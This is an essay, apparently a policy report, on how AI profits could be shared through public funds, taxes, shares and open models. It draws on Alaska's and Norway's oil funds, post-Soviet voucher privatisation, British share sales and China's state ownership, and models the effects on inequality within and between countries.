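Taxes have the advantage of reaching companies that a public fund did not buy. A fund that held only OpenAI and Anthropic would miss the gains if a newer developer or a chip maker earned most of the profit. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) argue that policies that work in many different AI scenarios would be especially valuable. A broad fund combined with the power to tax companies it missed fits that description better than either alone.

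### Which rights does each design share?

Nearly all these proposals share income, and hardly any give people the right to use AI. An exception is Sam Altman's idea of "universal basic compute", which Berggruen and Gardels describe. Everyone would receive a share of a powerful AI system's capacity, which they could use, sell or donate. The share would be valuable while chips were scarce, but its price would fall as chips became plentiful.

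| Design | Who gets the income | Who makes the decisions | Right to use AI | Does it reach compute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Everyone | Citizens or a fund, if the shares carry votes | No | Yes, if it includes hardware companies |
| Roemer's coupons | Everyone, through funds they choose | Mainly the mutual funds | No | Yes, if it includes hardware companies |
| Purpose trust | The trust's stated cause | Trustees | Only if the purpose requires it | Only machines the company owns |
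| Data equity | People who supplied data | Mainly the developer | No | No |
| Partial common ownership | A public fund, through fees | Approved operators, within public rules | No | No |
| Windfall clause | Causes meant to benefit everyone | Existing owners | No | Only if hardware companies sign |
| Compute and robot permits | Adult citizens, mostly | Companies, under a government cap | No | Yes |
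| Universal basic compute | Anyone who sells their slice | The system's owners | Yes | Yes, but only its use |

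## What happened under earlier mixtures of private and public ownership?

Governments have tried parts of these designs with oil fields, factories and utilities. Alaska and Norway save oil money in public funds. Russia and the Czech Republic gave citizens shares in state companies, while Britain sold shares in its own. China's government kept most of its large companies while a private economy grew around them. We can't observe the same country under fully private and fully public ownership at the same time, so the best way to judge whether inequality under mixed ownership fell between the two is to compare each place with its own past or its neighbours.

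### Alaska's dividend and the distribution of income

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976, after legislators had quickly spent an early oil windfall of nearly $900 million. The fund invests part of the state's oil royalties in shares, bonds and property. Since 1982, nearly everyone who has lived in Alaska for a year, including children, has received an equal yearly dividend. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) puts the dividend at $331 in 1984 and $2,072 in 2015.

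Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend reduces poverty a lot and inequality only slightly. Berman (2024), in *A rising tide that lifts all boats*, used census records since 1990 to calculate Alaskans' incomes with and without the dividend, correcting for payments to children that official statistics miss. The dividend reduced the number of people below the poverty line by 20–40%. Among rural Indigenous Alaskans, it lowered the poverty rate from 28% to less than 22%. It reduced the Gini coefficient for income by 0.02.

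A simple formula shows why the second effect is so small. If people's other income averages μ and has a Gini coefficient of G, an equal payment of d to everyone changes the coefficient to:

G × μ/(μ + d)

If the Gini coefficient is 0.42, an equal payment to everyone worth 5% of average income lowers it to 0.40. Halving it would take a payment as large as average income from all other sources. A few thousand dollars can lift a poor family over the poverty line without much changing the gap between that family and a rich one.

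Alaska's fund is also very large for the state's population. It held $91.9 billion in 2026, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), or about $124,000 per resident. 5% stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic would together be worth $441 per American, about 1/280 as much.

Kozminski and Baek (2017), by contrast, used time-series methods and found that the dividend makes Alaska's incomes more unequal in both the short and the long run. They suggest that rich households invest the money while poor ones spend it. Guettabi (2019), in *What do we know about the effects of the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend?*, points out that this explanation conflicts with spending records. In a study by Lorenz Kueng, the highest-income households spent about 70% of the dividend on everyday goods and services, while the lowest-income households spent about 10%.

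Another reason to doubt the result is that the dividend formula depended on the fund's investment returns over five years, and good returns also enrich people who own shares privately. Dividends and inequality could therefore rise together without either causing the other. Berman's calculation is better evidence of the direct effect, although it assumes that the dividend doesn't change how much people work, save or move.

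### Does the dividend discourage work?

Jones and Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of states that had resembled it before the dividend began in 1982, a method called synthetic control. They found no effect on the share of Alaskans with a job, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%. Some of these people may have cut their hours, but others may not have worked at all without the dividend.

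The result is surprising because people who receive unearned income usually work a little less. Jones and Marinescu calculate from a study of lottery winners that the dividend should have reduced the share of Alaskans with jobs by 1.7 percentage points. Alaskans also spend the money locally, which should have raised the share by about 1 point. Together, these effects should have lowered the share by 0.7 points, but the main estimate was a rise of 0.1. The difference is small enough that it could be an error in the comparison with other states.

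Studies that compare individual Alaskans find that some do work less. Guettabi reports that Feinberg and Kuehn (2018) compared long-term residents with newcomers and with people in Hawaii and Montana, and found that a 10% larger family dividend was associated with about 1.7% fewer hours of work for married women and 1.2% fewer for men. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer (2019) found that an extra $1,000 per person slightly raised men's employment in the following months but reduced employed women's hours by 4%. Over a whole year, the two effects together reduced work by less than 0.2%.

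These results can all be true, because a comparison between Alaskans shows how a person responds to a larger payment but leaves out the jobs that everybody's spending creates. None of the studies shows what people would do with enough money to live on, because the average family received only about $3,900 a year. If AI did most of the valuable work, a fall in people's willingness to work would reduce economic output much less than it would today.

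### Who decides how much Alaskans receive?

The fund has lasted better than the dividend. The state constitution protects the fund's principal but lets legislators spend the earnings. They stopped following the dividend formula in 2016, and the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that they did not have to pay the full amount, according to the Juneau Independent. Since 2018, legislators have also used the earnings to balance the state budget.

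In 2025 Alaska paid each resident a dividend of $1,000, when the formula would have given about $3,800 (Bohrer 2025, *Alaskans get money every year from the state's oil wealth fund*). The Juneau Independent reported that this was the lowest dividend on record after inflation. The 2026 dividend was also $1,000, plus a $200 energy payment. Keithley (2026), who advocates larger dividends, estimates in *The Friday column* that the total shortfall for 2026 is about $1.8 billion.

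Most of the money the fund pays out now goes to public services. It sent the state $3.8 billion in its latest financial year, about two-thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend as they choose. A $1,000 dividend for nearly 600,000 people costs less than a sixth of the $3.8 billion. According to Stone (2026), in *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices*, state senate president Gary Stevens calls the rest a dividend too, because without it Alaska would need an income or sales tax.

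Stevens is right that residents benefit from these services, but the choice between a smaller dividend and a new tax still affects inequality. Cutting everyone's dividend by $1,000 takes 5% of a $20,000 income but only 0.5% of a $200,000 income. *Alaska's Fiscal Options* (2026), by researchers at the University of Alaska, compared dividend cuts with several taxes and spending cuts and found that the dividend cuts hurt lower-income households most. A commentary in The Alaska Current (2026) argues that wealthy Alaskans benefited most from the oil money, because they gained far more from the end of the state income tax than anyone did from dividends.

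Since 2020, legislators have approved larger dividends in election years, according to the Chilkat Valley News. Bill Walker, the governor who first departed from the formula, now proposes ending the dividend with a single $10,000 payment, as Stone (2026) reports in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program with $10K payout*. That equals about eight years of dividends at the 2026 level, or less than three years under the formula.

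Even the rule on saving has weakened. For two years in a row, legislators have not moved any of the fund's earnings into the protected principal to offset inflation, according to Alaska News' *The Permanent Fund earned $8.2 billion* (2026). The money is still in the fund, but a future legislature could spend more of it.

### Norway's taxes, shares and savings

The Norwegian state collects oil income in several ways. Oil companies pay a marginal tax rate of 78% on their profits. The state also owns direct stakes in many oil and gas fields, paying a share of their costs and receiving the same share of their revenue. It owns 67% of Equinor, the largest operator, and so receives most of the company's dividends.

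Norway's government puts its net oil income into a savings fund, the Government Pension Fund Global. Since 2001, a guideline has limited what governments take out, on average over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. Parliament set this at 4% a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017. By 2025 the fund was worth roughly $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian.

*Capital Accumulation, Private Property and Rising Inequality in China, 1978-2015* (Piketty, Yang and Zucman, 2017) reports that the public share of Norway's national wealth rose from 30% to 60% between 1978 and 2015. Most of this public wealth is held abroad. The paper describes Norway's sovereign wealth fund as mainly a source of money for the state rather than a way to direct industry, although the fund sometimes uses its shares to promote social or environmental goals.

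Much of this money would have reached the state even if it had owned no shares. In recent years, taxes have brought in more than half of the government's oil income. If a field makes a profit of 100 after all costs, a 78% tax alone gives the state 78. If the state also owns 30% of the field, it gets 30 as an owner and 54.6 in tax on the other 70. The total is 84.6, only 6.6 more than from the tax alone.

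With a tax of 21%, the American rate on corporate profits, the same stake would raise the state's income from 21 to 44.7. Direct ownership adds more than three times as much at this rate as it does at Norway's. Shares therefore matter more for a government that can't tax AI companies at Norway's rate than they do for Norway.

Strong unions, public services and ordinary taxes are more likely explanations for Norway's low income inequality than its oil fund. Incomes were already fairly equal before the fund's first deposit in 1996, and Denmark and Sweden are about as equal without a comparable fund. The fund sends no cheques to households, but it pays for roughly a quarter of government spending, so it probably helps Norway keep its public services as the population ages.

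### Shares for every citizen in Russia and the Czech Republic

Russia tried to turn its citizens into shareholders in less than two years. From October 1992, each of its 148 million citizens could collect a voucher. They could exchange it for shares in state companies, place it with an investment fund or sell it for cash. By mid-1994, Russia had privatised more than 15,000 companies this way.

Many people sold their vouchers cheaply. Prices had risen more than twentyfold during 1992, so families with few savings left needed cash immediately. Nobody could say what a voucher was worth, because few companies had meaningful accounts. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who advised on the programme, calculated that at the auction prices, all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, or about $80 per person.

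Managers and workers also had first claim on shares in their own companies. In most companies they chose terms that let them buy 51% of the votes cheaply, and together they ended up with about two-thirds of the shares in a typical company. Managers then bought out workers, some of whom were owed wages. In 1995 the government borrowed from a few banks, using shares in about a dozen large companies as security. It did not repay the loans, and the banks or their allies got the shares in auctions with little competition.

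Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky (2005) showed that 22 private business groups accounted for about 40% of sales by 2003 in a World Bank survey of Russia's large industrial companies. Filip Novokmet, Thomas Piketty and Gabriel Zucman (2018) estimate that the richest tenth of Russians received less than 25% of income in 1990–91 and more than 45% in 1996. Inequality had risen from the level of a state-owned economy almost to a level that was high even among private ones. But the vouchers were only one cause, along with inflation that destroyed savings and a shrinking economy.

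In the Czech programme, adults could buy a booklet of points for about a week's average wage and use the points to bid for shares. They could not sell the points, a restriction that Russia's programme lacked, but they could place them with private investment funds. Some funds promised to pay back ten times the price of the booklet within a year or so. In the first round, in 1992, people placed about 72% of their points with funds.

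Some fund managers then took value out of the companies they controlled. For instance, a manager could have a company sell its products cheaply to a business he owned. Czechs called this "tunnelling", a word that Simon Johnson and colleagues brought into economics in 2000. Courts and regulators did little to stop it, and ordinary shareholders could often sell their shares only at a very low price. By the late 1990s, a few large owners controlled most of the companies.

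Concentrated ownership had some advantages. Using data from 1992 to 1997, Stijn Claessens and Simeon Djankov studied 706 Czech companies and found that those with more concentrated ownership were more profitable and productive. A person who owns a thousandth of a percent of a factory has little reason to check what its managers do. A scheme that spreads shares widely therefore needs somebody to represent the small owners, and the Czech funds did this badly.

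Czech income inequality rose much less than Russia's. The Czech Gini coefficient rose from about 0.20 in the late 1980s to about 0.26 in the mid-1990s and remained one of the lowest in the world. Most families still lived on wages or pensions, so who owned the factories made little difference to their income. In an economy run by AI, the same concentration of shares would increase income inequality far more.

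### What became of Britain's small shareholders?

Britain's government sold shares instead of giving them away. In November 1984 it sold just over half of British Telecom for £3.9 billion to institutions and more than two million people. Buyers initially paid 50p of the full price of 130p a share, and the partly paid shares were worth about 93p by the end of the first day. The buyers gained about £1.3 billion in total, at the expense of taxpayers who had bought no shares.

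The sales created many shareholders, but most of them owned very little. The number of British adults who owned shares rose from about 3 million in 1979 to 11 million in 1991, while the part of the stock market that individuals owned directly fell from 28% in 1981 to about 20% by 1990. By 2022 it was 11%, and foreign investors owned more than half of the market.

Selling shares was easy, and it was often sensible for people who had made a quick profit on a single company and had little reason to keep the risk. The government offered bonus shares to people who kept their British Telecom shares for three years, which delayed some sales. Pension funds bought many of the shares, so some households still owned them indirectly. The long fall in individual share ownership had also begun well before the first privatisations.

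The public stake shrank too. The government initially kept almost half of British Telecom, but sold the rest in 1991 and 1993. According to Piketty and colleagues, the British state owned between 15% and 25% of national wealth in the mid-1970s. By 2015, its debts were slightly larger than its assets.

Income inequality in Britain rose steeply over these years, from a Gini coefficient of about 0.25 in 1979 to 0.34 by 1990. Wages, unemployment and tax cuts for high earners explain much more of the rise than share sales do. In a 2004 book on the whole privatisation programme, the economist Massimo Florio found modest gains in efficiency and a transfer from poorer to richer households. Britain had a mixed economy before and after the sales, so its record shows what happened when the private sector grew, but isn't evidence about fully private or fully public ownership.

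### China's large public share

Of these countries, China has come closest to a lasting mixture of private and public ownership. Piketty and colleagues combined national accounts, household surveys and income tax data to track ownership and inequality there from 1978 to 2015.

| | 1978 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Public share of national wealth | 70% | 30% |
| Private share of housing | 50% | 95% |
| State's share of companies | about 95% | about 60% |
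| Income share of the richest tenth | 27% | 41% |
| Income share of the poorest half | 27% | 15% |

The public share fell mostly because private wealth grew faster. Public wealth stayed at roughly two and a half times national income, while private wealth rose from about one times national income to more than four and a half times. A government can therefore lose much of its share of the economy without becoming poorer. Housing was the main exception, because families acquired homes that the state or their employers had owned.

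In 1978, the poorest half of China's population received about the same share of income as the poorest half in the Nordic countries. By 2015, their share in China had fallen to between America's 12% and France's 22%. Average income per adult rose about eightfold, so the poorest half's average income still more than quadrupled.

The study can't show how much state companies limited inequality. Piketty and colleagues had no information on who benefits from the government's profits, so they assumed that people benefit in proportion to their other income. Under that assumption, the profits don't change measured inequality. If the government spent its profits mainly on poor families, true inequality would be lower than the estimate, and if officials and their friends captured them, it would be higher.

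The estimates have other weaknesses. Detailed tax data begin only in 2006, so the estimates for earlier years use household surveys adjusted with corrections from later years. These corrections are large. In recent years, they raised the richest tenth's share of income from 31% in the surveys to 41%, which may still be too low. Farmland is also hard to classify as public or private, because families may use and inherit it but lose it if they move permanently to a city. Different assumptions about farmland change the public share considerably in 1978 but very little in 2015.

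The mix of ownership and the level of inequality both seem to have settled. The state's share of companies stopped falling around 2007 and may have risen since. Inequality rose most between the mid-1980s and the mid-2000s. In the World Inequality Lab's 2026 figures, which Voronoi summarises, the richest tenth receive about 43% of income and the poorest half 14%, close to the 2015 estimates. The state owns most of the corporate sector, but citizens have no personal claim on its profits and little say in how the government uses them.

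### Which rules went with lasting stakes?

| Stake | Could individuals sell it? | Rule on saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska's fund | No | Constitution protects the principal | Fund survives, but dividends are far below the formula |
| Norway's fund | No | Spend only the expected real return | Fund has grown |
| Russian vouchers | Yes, at once | None | Insiders and business groups took control |
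| Czech shares | Yes, but not the points | None | Funds and then large owners took control |
| British share sales | Yes | Bonus for waiting three years | Small holders' part of the market shrank |
| Chinese state companies | No | No claim for citizens to protect | State still owns most company shares |

Ownership stayed broad only where individuals could not sell. In the Czech case, a ban on selling voucher points only postponed the sales, so a restriction has to cover the shares themselves. It also has to cover control, because people who could not sell their points still handed them to funds, which abused that control.

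A ban on individual sales does not stop a government from spending a collective fund's money. Nauru, a small Pacific island, saved income from its phosphate mines in a public trust and lost most of it through bad investments and overspending. Alberta set up an oil fund in 1976, the same year as Alaska, but stopped depositing regular oil revenue in 1987. If we studied only Alaska and Norway, collective funds would look safer than they are.

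A rule's legal strength doesn't explain on its own whether governments follow it. Alaska's dividend formula is still in state law, but legislators ignore it. Norway's spending limit is only a guideline, yet governments of different parties have mostly kept to it. Norway has an income tax and a sales tax, so its government seldom has to choose between keeping to its limit and paying teachers. Alaska has neither tax at the state level, so its legislators have to choose between the dividend and public services every year.

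Broad support also matters. Alaska's dividend was partly meant to give residents a reason to defend the fund, and it seems to have protected the principal. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40% of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference to their lives. But residents also want schools and low taxes. If a fund had to replace wages, many more people would depend on each payment, which might make cuts politically impossible or overspending irresistible.

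### Is AI enough like oil?

A government that wants a share of AI profits starts from a weaker position than Alaska or Norway did. An oil company that dislikes the terms can leave, but it can't take the oil. Alaska owned the land above its largest field, and Norway claimed the resources under its part of the North Sea in 1963, six years before its first major discovery. Both could set terms before anyone had built a business there. Shareholders already own the leading AI developers, which can move people and software between countries.

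Data centres are also fixed in place, which gives a government some power over the companies that use them. Suppose a finished data centre takes in $100 million a year and costs $20 million a year to run. Its owner would rather pay a yearly charge of up to $80 million than close it.

But the owner also has to recover the cost of the building and the chips. If that takes another $70 million a year, including a normal return, only $10 million is rent. A charge above $10 million would stop anyone from building the next data centre. If the same data centre would cost $4 million a year more in another country, a charge above $4 million would lead the owner to build it there instead.

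An oil company makes a similar calculation before it drills, but it can't build the same field somewhere else. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so the owner of a data centre soon has another chance to leave. The reply about data centres is therefore right for existing ones but much weaker for future ones. It becomes stronger if suitable sites are scarce, for example because few places have enough electricity. The rent then comes from the site, and a government can take part of it without driving the industry away.

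Companies still have reason to invest under Norway's oil tax because they can deduct what they spend on exploration and equipment. In the data-centre example, a 78% tax on the $10 million of rent would collect $7.8 million and still leave the owner with more than a normal return. A company would stay unless moving cost less than the tax. But if chip makers had already taken the rent by charging high prices, there would be little left to tax at the data centre.

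Oil rents are less predictable than this comparison may suggest. Alaska's oil averaged $67 a barrel in the first eight months of the state's 2026 budget year, then rose above $100 during the war in Iran, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget*. Geologists can estimate how much oil is in a field, but nobody knows what it will sell for in ten years. Still, an oil state keeps its oil if one company fails, whereas a fund that owns shares in a failed AI developer may be left with nothing.

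Both oil funds dealt with this uncertainty by buying other assets. New oil money fell from 12.2% of the Alaska fund's value in 1982 to 0.6% in 2016, so the fund's returns now depend little on oil. A public AI fund could also exchange some of its shares in a few developers for a broad portfolio. It would then lose less if OpenAI or Anthropic failed, but it would gain much less if one of them took most of the industry's profit.

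## Who gains in countries that own little of the technology?

Few countries can copy Alaska or Norway, because most have no leading AI developer and little compute. Those without them will pay foreign companies for much of the AI they use. If those companies earn large profits, incomes within the paying countries may become more equal even as these countries fall further behind the ones where the owners live.

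### How a country can become more equal and poorer

Suppose two countries of the same size each produce 100, of which 20 is profit from AI. In each country, the richest tenth receive 30% of all other income and own 90% of any AI shares that residents hold. The table compares the case where each country owns its own AI with the case where residents of country A own all of it.

| | Each country owns its AI | A owns all the AI: country A | A owns all the AI: country B |
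|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 120 | 80 |
| Income of the richest tenth | 42 | 60 | 24 |
| Income of everyone else | 58 | 60 | 56 |
| Share of the richest tenth | 42% | 50% | 30% |

Country B is much more equal without its AI, but its richest tenth lose 18 and everyone else loses 2. Inequality rises within country A, between the two countries, and across their combined population. Growiec and colleagues also find in their model that sending capital and AI income abroad can reduce inequality among residents, but only by reducing their total income.

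The loss of 2 understates what ordinary people in B give up, because a government can tax its residents' profits more easily than foreigners' profits. If B owned its AI, taxed the profit at 30% and paid the money out equally, the poorer nine-tenths would have 62.8. If foreigners own the AI and B cannot tax their profit, the poorer nine-tenths have 56, or 11% less.

*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for the European Union, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In the paper's main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, yet budget deficits grow by almost 1% of output if public services keep up with demand. If governments freeze services at their present level instead, deficits shrink by 1.5% of output. But if foreigners finance all the new machines, deficits grow even with frozen services. Income paid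 abroad escapes consumption taxes, as well as capital taxes in countries that tax owners where they live.

In this model, foreign ownership is still better than no investment, because the extra machines raise wages. Country B may be richer than it was before AI, though poorer than if it owned the AI itself.

A country can also lose income without buying any AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* cites a 2021 warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could undo development strategies based on cheap labour. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with software, the Philippines loses the wages, while the bank, its customers and the AI's owners divide the saving. The Philippine government can't tax the software, because the sale takes place in the United States.

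### A simulated economy with a foreign owner

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models 2,000 households, along with companies, a government and the rest of the world, over 600 periods of automation. Robots work alongside routine workers, and AI alongside office and professional workers. Some households persistently earn higher returns on their savings than others, so wealth becomes concentrated over time.

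Whoever owns the AI collects a rent equal to a quarter of what the office and professional half of the economy produces, or about 13% of total output. The rent goes to resident shareholders if the owner is domestic. If the owner is foreign, companies pay the rent as a licence fee and deduct it from their taxable profits, so ordinary corporate tax misses it.

The Gini coefficient for household wealth settles at about 0.60 with a domestic owner and 0.54 with a foreign one. The richest tenth hold 47% of household wealth in the first case and 44% in the second, while the richest 1% hold about 17% in both. Part of this difference arises because a country's statistics leave out rich people who live elsewhere.

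A 5% yearly tax on wealth brings the domestic-owner economy back down to about 0.54, because the people who receive the rent are residents. A country with a foreign owner needs to tax the licence fee itself. The table shows how several policies perform in that case.

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Wealth Gini | Foreigners' share of the country's capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 0.544 | 69% |
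| No special tax, most AI servers abroad | 0 | 0.544 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 0.540 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 0.535 | 51% |
| 30% tax on outgoing licence fees, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 0.506 | 40% |

The last column matters most in the long run. An untaxed foreign owner spends its rent on shares in the country's other businesses and eventually owns about 69% of all capital there. Residents then lose the income from those businesses as well as from the AI. Taxing the rent leaves the owner with less money to buy those shares.

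Governments may find such taxes hard to keep. Wossnig points out that the United States treats digital taxes as discrimination against its companies and has threatened tariffs in response. Canada repealed its digital tax and India dropped a similar levy. The technology's owner can also book its fees in a low-tax country. In the simulation with several taxes applied at once, an owner that readily shifts its fees this way cuts the government's revenue from 7.6% of output to 5.3%.

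### How much depends on the assumptions?

The 69% figure depends on the very strong assumption that the two economies don't trade goods, so the foreign owner in the basic simulation can spend its rent only on the country's assets. If it takes the whole rent as goods, its share of the country's capital falls to zero, but less money goes into local investment and output settles at roughly 70–75% of its level in the basic version. A real owner would probably take some of the rent as goods and spend the rest on assets.

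The permanent rent is just as important, because foreign investment leads to foreign control in this model only if there is a large rent that competition never removes. In a simpler version without the rent, foreigners start with 60% of the country's capital and end up with less than 5%, even if nobody taxes them. Domestic savers and the government buy most of the new shares and gradually dilute the foreign stake.

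Nobody knows how large that rent will be. Wossnig bases the assumption on profit margins in other industries, and notes that the leading AI developers were still losing money. If developers' pricing power grew as AI spread, the rent could rise to a quarter of output and the foreign share of capital to 82%. With enough competition, both would fall toward zero.

The effect of a wealth tax also varies greatly between versions of the model. In the simpler version, a 2% tax cuts the wealth Gini from 0.63 to about 0.15, a far larger drop than the 5% tax produces in the comparison of owners. Wossnig warns that part of the larger drop is mechanical, because the government receives shares at their accounting value and share prices never react. Neither result is a sound basis for choosing a tax rate.

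Wossnig trusts the ranking of policies more than the numbers, which seems right. A tax on licence fees captures a foreign owner's rent better than a tax on robots does, whatever the size of the rent. But the simulation leaves out what people gain when AI makes goods cheaper, so it probably makes foreign ownership look worse than it would be.

### Shares open to the whole world

Residents of such a country can also receive some of the rent by owning part of the company that collects it. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that private companies develop advanced AI and sell shares to people, funds and governments everywhere. The government of the country where a company is based (the host) would regulate it but promise not to seize it or impose punitive taxes.

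Shares could carry different numbers of votes. In one example, anyone may buy shares with one vote each, but only founders or citizens of countries that accept common safety rules may hold shares with ten or a thousand votes. Investors from any single country might own at most 20%.

Bostrom describes this arrangement as roughly the present system, made more open and more secure, though he says he doesn't hold the idea with great conviction. Anthropic's stock-market listing moved the world a little closer to it.

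Bostrom's main argument for open investment is that it would be fairer than nationalisation. If the United States nationalised AI development, 95.8% of the world's people would own none of it. Even if all Americans had equal stakes, the worldwide Gini coefficient for ownership would be about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for worldwide share ownership is 0.90–0.92, so he concludes that open investment would distribute ownership more equally.

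His estimate for shares looks too low. If a fraction p of people own shares, and the Gini coefficient among those owners is g, the coefficient for everyone is:

1 − p × (1 − g)

More than half of American families own shares, and the overall American coefficient is above 0.9, which implies a g of at least 0.83. If shares were divided as unequally among shareholders worldwide, nearly half of humanity would have to own some to bring the global figure down to 0.92. If fewer than about a quarter of people owned shares, the figure would be above 0.96, and private ownership would be more unequal than the national project. Open investment would still spread ownership across more countries, but mainly among their richer residents.

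Bostrom also considers two international alternatives. One is a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre. It might share benefits more fairly, but governments would have to pay for it, and having staff from many countries would make it hard to keep secrets. The other is modelled on Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded by treaty, in which member governments held shares and voted roughly in proportion to their investment and use.

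An Intelsat for AI would have an advantage for countries that own little of the technology, because its treaty could exempt members' shares of the profit from the host country's tax. With a private company, the host collects most of the tax on profits. Bostrom still prefers companies because they already exist and can raise private money, while a treaty could take years to negotiate.

### Who can buy, who decides and who might seize the company?

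People without savings can't buy shares. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair but replies that they would probably have even less influence over a national project or a closely held private company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares for them.

A public investment fund that pays citizens is more practical for Norway than for a poor country. Suppose a government wants to pay each citizen $100 a year from a fund that distributes 5% of its value annually. The fund needs to hold $2,000 per person, which is a year's income in a country where people earn $2,000 on average. If the government borrows the money, the interest may exceed the payments to citizens.

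If a government can afford shares in AI companies, they are especially useful insurance for a country that depends on exporting office work, because they should gain value if AI replaces that work.

Buying shares in AI companies may give other countries little control. The host government could stop a company from selling its best models abroad, and foreign shareholders would then receive profits from AI they weren't allowed to use. Bostrom replies that other governments could vote their shares, regulate AI products within their own borders and bargain through diplomacy. Votes would help little at a company like Anthropic, whose founders control most of the general vote. A company and its host government could each stop a dangerous project, whereas only the government could stop a purely national one. But this check protects foreigners only when their interests match those of the company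 or the host.

The host government might also seize the company. Bostrom thinks this is a serious risk because a company that earned enormous profits while eliminating jobs would be a tempting target. To guard against it, he suggests treaties, overseas holding companies, and keeping some data centres and model weights abroad. Data centres could also be built to shut down unless enough foreign governments kept sending coded approval. A government that considers AI vital to its security seems unlikely to allow that.

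He trusts self-interest more, since politicians and business leaders who own shares would have a reason to oppose a seizure. That motive would protect foreign investors only if the host country treated all shareholders alike. The host country could instead compensate its own citizens and leave foreign investors with nothing.

### Shares, open models or public computers?

| Stake | Income | Use of AI | Control |
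|---|---|---|---|
| Purchased shares | Yes, in proportion to the money invested | No | Votes, if the shares carry them |
| Open-weight models | No | Yes, with suitable machines | Over the downloaded copy |
| Public compute at home | Only if it earns more than it costs | Yes, up to its capacity | Over who gets access and for what |
| Another country's national fund | No | No | No |

Open-weight models are worth more to a country without AI companies than to one with them. If competition from a free model lowers prices in the United States, many American customers lose part of what they save because they own shares in the companies whose profits fall. Customers in Kenya own little of those companies, so the country as a whole keeps nearly all of the saving.

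Backing open models also avoids a dispute over taxes. In Wossnig's simulation, competition from open models removes the foreign rent as effectively as a tax does, but raises no revenue for the government. Workers' share of income barely changes, because the owners of local AI computers gain too. A government that wanted poorer residents to benefit would have to tax those gains.

A free model is little use without machines, electricity and people who can adapt it to local languages and needs. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (2026) therefore calls for finance and technical support to build this capacity in more places. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposes that donors and development banks help pay for computing time in low- and middle-income countries, with priority for public-interest projects. It puts the cost of training one large language model at $300–400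 million, so adapting an existing open model is far more realistic for most of these countries.

Publicly owned servers at home would let a country keep running an open model if a foreign supplier raised its prices or withdrew its service. But they might not bring in much money. In Wossnig's simulation, moving AI servers into the country has almost no lasting effect on income or ownership, because the profit goes to the owner of the model.

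Growiec and colleagues expect the opposite, because nearly all income in their model eventually goes to physical capital. A country that ran free AI models on rented machines would then still send most of the income abroad, so owning data centres would matter a great deal. But the country would have to keep replacing the chips in its data centres, and might need a foreign government's permission to buy them.

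This disagreement affects which stake a country should choose. Open models are the cheapest protection if the rent comes from software, while machines are more valuable if it comes from hardware. A broad portfolio of software and hardware shares would pay in either case, but only a country with money to invest can buy one. A poor country would probably do best to start with open models and enough shared computing to run them.

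### A national fund stops at the border

The American proposals for a public fund would pay Americans. If the estimated $7 trillion in Senator Sanders's proposed fund were instead divided among the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, each person would have a share of about $850 and receive $43 a year. The annual payment would be trivial for most Americans but would equal two weeks' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

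A compulsory fund could also make foreigners poorer. Suppose foreign investors own 20% of an American AI company, and the company issues enough new shares for a public fund to own half. The foreigners' stake falls to 10%, while the combined stake of American investors and the fund rises from 80% to 90%. Diluting Anthropic's shareholders this way would reduce inequality among Americans, but Norway's savings fund, which has an indirect interest of $4–5 billion in the company, would lose at least $2 billion.

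Such a levy is close to the punitive tax that Bostrom wants host governments to rule out, so the two proposals would be hard to combine. A national fund that bought shares on the market would avoid this conflict, but people abroad who owned no shares would still get nothing from it.

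## Do the shares in the mixture stay where they are set?

A country that starts with a large public fund, private AI companies and good open models may not keep them in the same proportions. Rich owners can save a larger share of their income than a fund that pays citizens, and companies dilute their existing shareholders when they raise money by issuing shares. Developers can stop publishing their models. A government can also seize a company, or drive investors abroad by threatening to.

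### A fund that pays citizens grows more slowly

Suppose a public fund and a group of private owners each start with $100 of capital and earn 15% a year. The fund pays out 5% of its value each year, the rate in the Sanders bill, while the owners spend 1% of theirs, so the fund grows by 10% a year and the owners' capital by 14%. After 20 years the fund has $673 and the owners have $1,374, and the fund's share of the total has dropped from 50% to 33%.

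If r is the return, p the fund's payout rate and c the owners' spending rate, the fund's share after t years is:

1 / (1 + ((1 + r − c)/(1 + r − p))^t)

The rate of return hardly matters. If everyone earned 5% instead of 15%, the fund would still end up with 31%, because the drift comes almost entirely from the difference between paying out 5% and spending 1%. The table shows other payout rates, including Norway's 3%.

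| Yearly payout rate | Fund's share after 20 years | After 40 years | Yearly payment at the start | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 50% | $1 | $14 | $189 |
| 3% | 41% | 33% | $3 | $29 | $279 |
| 5% | 33% | 19% | $5 | $34 | $226 |

The payments keep growing even as the fund's share falls, so citizens might not notice the drift or mind it. Lowering the payout rate from 5% to 3% would cost them money for the first 28 years, and lowering it to 1%, which would hold the fund's share at half, would cost them money for 45 years. But the drift increases inequality. In the earlier benchmark where capital earns 70% of income, a fall in the public share from 50% to 33% would raise the richest tenth's share of income from 44% to about 54%.

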